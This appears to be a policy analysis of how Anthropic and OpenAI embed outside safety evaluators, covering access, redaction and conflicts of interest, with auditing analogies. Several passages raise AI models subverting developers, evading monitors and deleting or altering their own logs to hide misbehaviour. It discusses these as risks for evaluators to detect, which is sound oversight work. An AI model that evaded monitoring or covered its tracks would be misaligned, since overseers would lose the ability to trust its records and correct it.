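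Before publication, OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had. But they disclosed that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgements in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

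This disclosure is unusually candid, and it shows how a developer can affect a report without asking for any deletions. The investigators wanted other companies to allow similar investigations, which gave them a non-financial reason to be gentle. Readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. METR would like investigations to depend less on goodwill. The Decoder reported that METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

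### September's promises and October's talks

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. As a first step, he proposed that developers accept embedded evaluators with the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

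In the negotiations that followed, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and as late as 5 October they wanted that control to be strict. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. By 8 October, according to one of these people, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened in some of the talks.

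Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

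The account of the talks comes from anonymous sources, but the companies' replies support part of it. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI confirmed that it redacts reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer decides what counts as confidential, such a clause may work much like a veto over publication.

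### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its own scheme on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
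- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- The third tier has similar publication rights, plus access much like an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in it.

Anthropic has also announced work with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic may widen SecureBio's access and right to publish once the current review is finished. A trial period is defensible for an evaluator that has never handled a developer's secrets. It also means that a new evaluator must first produce a report that Anthropic will approve, and that an evaluator hoping to reach a higher tier has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic.

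METR's six-person team has company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details too, after internal approval, when the matter is important enough. The team is bound by confidentiality agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

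Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can insist on redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This right discourages Anthropic from making unjustified redactions, because readers will suspect that they hide something embarrassing. Readers also have some reason not to worry about a redaction that METR accepts.

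Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners have legal powers and stay whether or not the bank likes their findings, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November and said its agreements with them also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro quotes OpenAI as promising them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. OpenAI gives each assessor the access its task requires.

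Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

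Apollo will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. Testing a finished model would not be enough to settle the claims under review, because two of them concern how OpenAI trained its models and what the models did while employees used them.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have tentatively agreed to a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

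Transluce, a research laboratory that studies and evaluates AI models, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training. OpenAI and Transluce intend to continue with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would include examining how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns.

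The table compares these agreements with METR's at Anthropic. A dash means that the term does not appear in the accounts by Reuters, Clubic, thezvi and Mother Jones.

| Term | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: Apollo | OpenAI: METR | OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI: Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | Misalignment in one large training run | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Model internals during training |
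| Duration | – | Four months | – | Six weeks | – |
| Staff contact | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Pre-approved staff, others after involving OpenAI | – | Pre-approved researchers | – |
| Off limits | Customer data, privileged material, most architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for feasibility, security or intellectual property | Anything outside the agreed run and access | Models and documents not selected by OpenAI | – |
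| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto | Two reports | After redaction | After redaction, but nothing on internal-only models | Selected findings |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Contesting a redaction | May say whether it was justified | May explain its effect on the conclusions | May disclose major redactions | May disclose major redactions | May disclose major redactions |

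Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She thought only two of the four could talk to employees at all. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

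Korbak's description seems fair on access. An employee can ask almost anyone an unplanned question and follow up on the answer, whereas Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with anyone not on the list. In its October proposal, METR said researchers studying unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions. However, OpenAI is opening training data and unreleased checkpoints to outsiders, which goes further than the testing it arranged for GPT-5.

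### What Apollo may report from conversations

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If it lacks access to those records, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can't report what the engineer said, but it can report that it asked for an attestation about monitoring, did not get one, and is therefore less sure that monitors would have caught misbehaviour.

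There are good reasons for such a rule. Employees get things wrong, speak loosely and know only part of what goes on, and their published remarks can seem more authoritative than they intended. A formal statement also makes it harder for the company to deny the facts later.

But the rule gives managers the most control over the statements they most want to keep unpublished. Readers will learn that evidence is missing, but not how serious the gap is. Apollo must also tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and when only a few employees are on the approved list, managers may be able to guess who talked. Employees who foresee this may say less. Apollo can reduce the risk by asking for documents first and requesting an attestation only when it finds none, but this requires access to the right documents.

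### Testing the programmes against the Evaluator Forum's letter

Evaluators and researchers had set out what they considered acceptable two months before OpenAI's announcement. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, gathered more than 100 signatures at first and over 200 by October. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They also include people who work for evaluators and stand to gain from better terms. The letter has five conditions:

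1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. The developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and does not make any payment depend on their findings.
2. The developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the board, and the developer can redact only through a time-limited process that protects a short list of interests, such as privacy and security.
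4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue even if their findings are unflattering.
5. Evaluators have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

| Condition | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's four agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Largely met | Met in part, and least by Goodfire |
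| Several viewpoints | Not met at the highest tier | Largely met |
| Openness | Largely met | Met in part |
| Protection from retaliation | Not shown | Not shown |
| Employee-level access | Largely met | Not met |

METR's independence is helped by its taking no payment for assessments, although developers give it access to models and computing credits. Apollo Research helps protect its own independence by removing anyone with a financial interest in a company from work on that company. But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, a power it could use to keep out its sternest critics. Goodfire is the least independent, because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work resemble a contractor's. SecureBio also falls short on independence, because it can't publish without Anthropic's approval.

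OpenAI gets more outside viewpoints than Anthropic, with four organisations working on different problems. Anthropic gives deep access only to METR, so an error in METR's approach might go unnoticed because no other outside organisation has comparable information. But thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR, by contrast, can publish on Anthropic's practices.

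On openness, Anthropic's terms come closest to the letter. METR has said its report will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work, and it can dispute redactions. Transluce's terms are much tighter. It cannot tell the public anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. Transluce accepted these terms two months after its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity. This suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power, though Transluce may also have thought that limited access was better than none.

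Neither programme has disclosed protection against lawsuits or a guarantee that evaluators will keep their access after a harsh report. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR has raised money elsewhere and would survive losing a developer's goodwill, but it could no longer do this kind of work at that company.

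Anthropic's exception for architecture goes beyond what the signatories would allow, since architecture is the company's own secret, not a customer's. How much this matters depends on how often Anthropic makes exceptions. If a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, METR would need to know about it to judge the risk.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have real reasons to restrict access. Evaluators could learn things that would help criminals, or things that would help rivals, such as the details of training or the amount of computing power used. The same evaluator may also work at rival companies, as METR does at Anthropic and OpenAI, and even an honest researcher advising one company cannot forget how another solved a problem.

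Attackers can also target evaluators. On 31 August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A small non-profit will still find it hard to defend itself as well as a large developer can, and each additional organisation with copies of sensitive material gives thieves another target. Having evaluators work on the developer's hardware in its offices, as METR does at Anthropic, reduces this risk.

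Evaluators can benefit from secrecy too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, describe this as a problem of *mutual privacy*. The developer wants to protect its model, and the evaluator wants to protect its unpublished test questions, because a developer that saw them could train the model to answer them. A fair arrangement therefore has to limit what each side learns about the other.

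Some company secrets are also evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can bear on a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a training method taught a model to hide its reasoning. The company may legitimately want to keep the method secret, but outsiders who don't know the method cannot check the conclusion or look for the same fault in other models.

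Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise records that no outsider may read. They would give the full report to the board and company executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. This is a reasonable compromise when the unredacted version reaches someone with the power and the will to act on it. An AI-written summary has the same weakness the investigators found in their AI agents at OpenAI, and if the developer supplies the summarising model, the auditor must also trust that model.

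Two of the measures discussed in October would have bigger drawbacks than they seem to. Barring evaluators from working at two developers at once would limit leaks, but it would also divide a small number of specialists among companies, undoing the pooling of expertise that Apollo considers an advantage of outside review. An employee who watches an embedded team may prevent theft, but he will also hear its interviews, and other employees may be less frank in front of him. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The information barriers METR has put around its Anthropic team seem a better way to prevent leaks, because they leave the team free to talk to anyone inside the company.

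### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) was published soon after the September pledges. As its title suggests, better access will not produce evidence by itself. An evaluator with an office and a company laptop can investigate, but also needs a definite question, a method that could give an unwelcome answer, and enough time and people to apply it.

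METR's six-person team may be too small to review a whole company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that the team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with the volume of internal documents, and that anything it does not reach will go unreviewed. Krell works for a security firm and offers no figures, but three investigators at OpenAI had already had this problem with a single incident.

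The answers also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model, the software around it or the way people use it. They want reviewers to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when one of them no longer holds. A report on Apollo's four months at OpenAI would then cover only the models and monitors Apollo examined, and a new model would need at least a partial review.

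Evaluators can review a large volume of records by sampling, provided they control the sampling. Suppose an evaluator draws 3,000 sessions at random from a complete log of internal use and finds no attempt to evade the monitors. If the evaluator would have recognised any such attempt, they can be 95 per cent confident that attempts occur in fewer than about one in 1,000 sessions. If the developer chose the 3,000 sessions, the evaluator can infer almost nothing about the rest of the log.

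Even the random sample may not be reassuring, because in a log of ten million sessions, a rate just under one in 1,000 would allow for nearly 10,000 attempts. To rule out rarer misconduct, the evaluator would need a much larger sample or a reliable way to search the whole log, which at present means using AI agents to read it. The log would also have to be complete, since an evaluator with unlimited access could still miss what a model did if the model can delete or alter its own records. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and recommended that companies protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

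## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Even an evaluator who can sample any record in a company needs someone to hire and pay them. If the developer does both, the evaluator has reason to worry that a harsh report could lose them work. Accountants, credit-rating agencies and pollution inspectors have worked under this arrangement for decades, and researchers have measured some of its effects.

### Four ties to the client

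A reviewer may depend on a client for the review fee, repeat business, or sales of other services. Individual reviewers may also have personal stakes, such as shares in the client or the hope of a job there. Even when the fee is fixed, the other business the reviewer could lose can be worth far more than the review.

Suppose an evaluation firm makes a profit of 1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, it costs the firm 4 million on average, four times its yearly profit from the contract. Now suppose another division makes 10 million a year by helping businesses install the developer's products, and the firm would lose that work too. The expected cost rises to 44 million, and the firm's partners can work this out without any threat from the developer.

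A reviewing organization's accounts don't reveal its staff's personal stakes in a developer. A non-profit may take no money from a developer, yet the researcher who writes its report may own shares in that developer, be married to one of its engineers or hope to work there next year.

Concern for their reputation can discourage reviewers from being lenient. *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) argues that an audit firm with many clients has more to lose if it is caught going easy on one of them, so large firms should be harder to influence. This argument is weaker for AI because there are only a few leading developers to work for, outsiders can seldom tell a lenient review from a sound one, and the developers themselves decide whether to hire reviewers known for being strict.

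### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where many polluting plants must have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

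The new system had four parts:

- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed rate.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of the plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the technicians' readings.

The researchers also checked auditors' readings under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys, but 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Careless measurement would have produced errors on both sides of the limit, so the auditors were probably choosing numbers that would pass.

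Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant's reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the reductions. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

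We can't determine from the experiment which part of the system produced the effect, because every plant in the reformed group received all the changes together. Random assignment stopped plants from replacing a strict auditor, the pool removed their control over the fee, and the second measurements made lying risky. Any one of these might have produced most of the effect alone. The accuracy bonus started a year later, but for the whole reformed group at once, so a comparison between the years would mix its effect with everything else that changed. People who cite Gujarat in favour of pooled funding are therefore claiming more than the experiment established, since the second measurements may have mattered more.

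Gujarat's repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy in AI. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney, but nobody has an instrument that measures whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Some evaluation work can be checked by repeating it, such as running a test of hacking ability or labelling a batch of transcripts, and a second team could redo a random tenth of it. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish a plant after an honest report. Without one, the plants might have kept polluting even if auditors told the truth.

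### Ratings that borrowers pay for

A credit-rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. American agencies once charged investors for ratings, then switched to charging issuers, the companies that were borrowing. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for a few years they rated the same bonds under different payment systems. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared their ratings in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds that were expected to bring it higher fees or that had weaker credit, whose issuers most needed a generous rating.

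The comparison is persuasive evidence that who pays affects ratings, because both agencies rated the same bonds. It does not show that the higher ratings were wrong, since S&P may have been too strict before.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) reports much clearer errors in the ratings of 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and bonds that banks cut into slices of differing risk. A leading agency often gave its top rating, AAA, to a larger part of a bundle than its own model supported, and the bundles with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated bundles met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang had no comparable ratings paid for by investors, so they could not attribute all of this to the issuers' fees. But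 the larger AAA portions came from adjustments that analysts made after running the model. A developer has similar room for judgement when it decides, after testing, whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Selling issuers services unrelated to ratings adds to the pressure on rating agencies. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, examined Indian agencies that did this. The agencies gave these customers higher ratings than did rivals without the extra business, and the customers defaulted more often than their ratings implied. Both effects grew with the amount the customer paid.

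### America's rules after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from it in 2000, including $27 million for work other than the audit. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which left companies paying for their own audits but changed who controls their relationship with the auditor.

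In a listed company, a committee of independent directors now appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The committee's members may not take consulting fees from the company. The auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or run its internal audit, though it may give tax advice if the committee agrees beforehand. The lead partner and the reviewing partner must hand over after five years, but the firm can stay. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit as the firm's employee during the previous year.

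The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms. Listed companies pay for it through a compulsory levy but have no say in which audits it inspects.

Managers still had influence after directors gained the formal right to appoint the auditor. In *Who's Really in Charge?*, Beck and Mauldin (2014) found that audit fees around the recession of the late 2000s fell more at companies with powerful finance chiefs and less at those with powerful audit committees. This is an example of the gap between formal and real authority that Aghion and Tirole described.

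Evidence for the ban on auditors selling other services is thin. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) used fee records from before the Act to test whether companies that bought more of these services from their auditor later had to correct their accounts more often. They found no consistent link for financial systems design or internal audit, two services that Congress later banned. Companies that bought more tax advice made fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful, while those that bought more of a loosely described group of miscellaneous services made more. Corrections reveal only the errors that somebody found, so the study may have missed audits in which a compliant auditor helped hide an error permanently.

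Studies of partner rotation disagree. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors in China required more changes to a company's accounts in a partner's last year and in the successor's first. Partners may take more care when they know that a colleague will soon read their files. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used the PCAOB's own data and found no evidence that quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little benefit from bringing in a new one. American partners already expect inspectors to read their files, which might explain why rotation adds less in the United States.

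The appointment rule would be the easiest for AI developers to copy. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's board could hire the outside evaluators, approve their fees and decide whether to renew their contracts. Reuters notes that the companies currently choose their own reviewers, and experts have raised concerns about independence as a result. Directors would still need to assess the evaluators themselves, or they would end up approving whichever one the research lead prefers.

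### Examiners who work inside banks

A reviewer on a public salary can also become too lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York permanently assigned teams of examiners to the largest banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. Beim's team interviewed the New York Fed's staff and wrote the *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*.

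The report found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, so they looked less hard for problems and pressed less firmly when they found them. Examiners needed information from bankers, and many thought they would get more by staying on good terms with them. One employee said they had seen examiners adopt the bank's point of view, which is known as capture, within three weeks on the job. The New York Fed's habits made this worse, because staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and the search for consensus softened their conclusions.

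Beim's evidence comes from interviews at one institution after a disaster, when people may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they had been. He did not compare resident examiners with those who visited banks from outside. His findings are still an awkward precedent for Anthropic, which has compared METR's embedded team to resident bank examiners. Like the New York examiners, the team is not paid by the company it reviews, but it works in Anthropic's offices and depends on Anthropic employees' willingness to talk.

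Jacob Krell, the security specialist whose comments appeared in Global Security Mag, pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners whose members rotate. A team of six can't rotate its members often without losing what they have learned. A colleague from outside the team could check for deference to Anthropic by reading drafts and asking why the team had softened a finding, but the confidentiality barrier that protects Anthropic's secrets stops most of METR from seeing the team's work. METR could restore some of this check by clearing one or two senior people to read everything while having no daily contact with Anthropic's staff.

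### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's Faculty unit will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because of the work's "importance and urgency", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but believes the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

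The direct payment matters less than Anthropic's other business with Accenture. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, training for about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude models, and a joint product to help companies adopt Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture also advertises a cybersecurity platform that the two companies launched together. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe for business use, it would damage a product that its parent company, Accenture, sells.

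Accenture fails the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an evaluator have no other significant business with the developer. Its business relationship with Anthropic would also prevent it from auditing Anthropic's accounts, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars auditors from direct business relationships with their clients. In 2004 an SEC judge banned the accounting firm Ernst & Young from taking new listed audit clients for six months because it had sold and installed PeopleSoft's business software in partnership with PeopleSoft while auditing the company's accounts. That arrangement was much like Accenture's with Anthropic.

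NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that when NPR asked about the potential conflict, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not address it. Anthropic did not reply.

Accenture would depend less on Anthropic's fees than a small evaluator would. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture in equal yearly payments, each would be about 0.3 per cent of revenue, far below the 10 or 15 per cent that starts to raise concern in other professions. Accenture's size also gives it the staff to expand quickly, and its consultants know how companies use these models. But Accenture also has a stake in how well Claude sells, which the fee-share test doesn't measure because it was designed to detect dependence on one client's fees.

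Working for several developers won't necessarily dilute that stake. The agreement is non-exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will evaluate other developers too. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic. If it also evaluated OpenAI, it would be reviewing two companies whose products it sells. Accenture could reduce the conflict by giving Faculty its own board, keeping Faculty's staff bonuses separate from sales of Claude and publishing the terms, but a developer that wanted to remove the conflict entirely would have to hire another reviewer.

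### Living on donations

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, which would rule out a fee from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. It is funded mainly by donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic could edit the published summary, but METR approved the final text.

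Donors now give METR large sums. RAND (2024) announced that the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, had committed about $38 million to a joint programme between METR and RAND, a policy research organisation. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. For comparison, Anthropic's billion is about $200 million a year.

Free products and access still tie METR to the companies. METR said in a disclosure quoted by NPR that working with unreleased models and using computing power it doesn't fully pay for "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also said that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people on the project the disclosure covered had close personal relationships with employees of the companies. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence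 because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

These ties are real, but METR lists them, which makes it easier for others to judge how much they matter. Refusing money did not give METR control over what Anthropic kept secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

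Donors can also gain too much influence. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to Epoch, a non-profit that measures AI progress. Coefficient Giving also supports the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the think tank that Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits. A few foundations with similar views could shape which risks evaluators study, even if none asks for a particular result.

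Organizations also differ on which gifts they accept from people in the industry. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, including gifts from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. An insurer that writes AI standards and could gain from a market in audits also gave money. AVERI does not plan to carry out audits, so it has less need than METR to refuse such gifts. But it wants to influence what an audit must include, and its donors have an interest in that too.

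### Shares, friends and the next job

Equity is the easiest personal stake to deal with. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are assessing. An evaluation firm can ask its staff to declare their holdings and keep shareholders off the relevant work, as Apollo Research does. But former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares for some time, so a firm that hires them may have to wait before assigning them to work on that company.

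Job prospects are harder to police because a reviewer's hope of being hired leaves no record. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) followed credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts rated their future employers more generously than other agencies did. The study found no such generosity towards the other companies they rated, which makes it unlikely that they were simply optimists.

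Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. In a small field, the number of companies a ban covers makes a large difference. Suppose the world has 100 qualified reviewers, and each of four developers employed a different 15 of them within the past two years. A two-year ban on former employees reviewing any developer would leave 40 eligible reviewers. If the ban covered only their former employer, 85 people could review each company. The narrower ban looks better for now, since a reviewer's bias about a former employer's rival is a smaller problem than having too few reviewers.

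If evaluators banned their staff from leaving to join a developer, they would have to pay people to accept the ban or recruit those who never wanted to work at a developer. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Under its new conflict policy, METR weighs "required skills and potential bias" against each other. This approach is realistic, provided somebody outside the project makes the judgment.

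### Changing who chooses

The remedies differ mainly in whether they take the choice of reviewer away from the developer.

| Remedy | Who chooses the reviewer | Dependence that remains | Effect on the supply of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict registers and cooling-off periods | Developer | Fees and repeat business | Reduces it |
| AEF-1 standard | Developer | Whatever the evaluator discloses | Little |
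| Appointment by independent directors | Directors | The company still pays | None |
| Pooled levy | The fund's managers | The fund may depend on its contributors | Can pay for training |
| Random assignment | A draw among approved firms | Firms need to stay on the approved list | Needs several firms with the same skills |
| Public funding | A government body | Political pressure, and closeness to the industry | Competes with developers' salaries |

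AEF-1 is a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily. It includes questions about conflicts of interest and evaluation conditions. The standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to NPR, SecureBio's answers for OpenAI's Astra model show that OpenAI agreed to five business days and SecureBio received four. Readers could see how rushed the work was, but the standard did not get SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

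Brundage and colleagues would add standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body like the PCAOB to supervise auditors and withdraw their accreditation. They also want research on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An accreditor would make a reputation for leniency damaging to auditors, a condition of DeAngelo's argument that AI evaluation doesn't currently meet.

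With a pooled fund, developers would no longer pay their reviewers directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each developer contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. The fund would select and pay the assessors, move them between companies after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

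The top of that range is only a quarter of the $200 million a year that Anthropic says it expects to invest, so the rate looks low if the fund is to replace direct payment. The choice of who manages the fund is a bigger problem. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, start the fund and that an independent non-profit run it. If contributions stay voluntary, the developers could withdraw together after several harsh reports. The levy that supports the PCAOB avoids this problem because companies must pay it and the SEC appoints the board.

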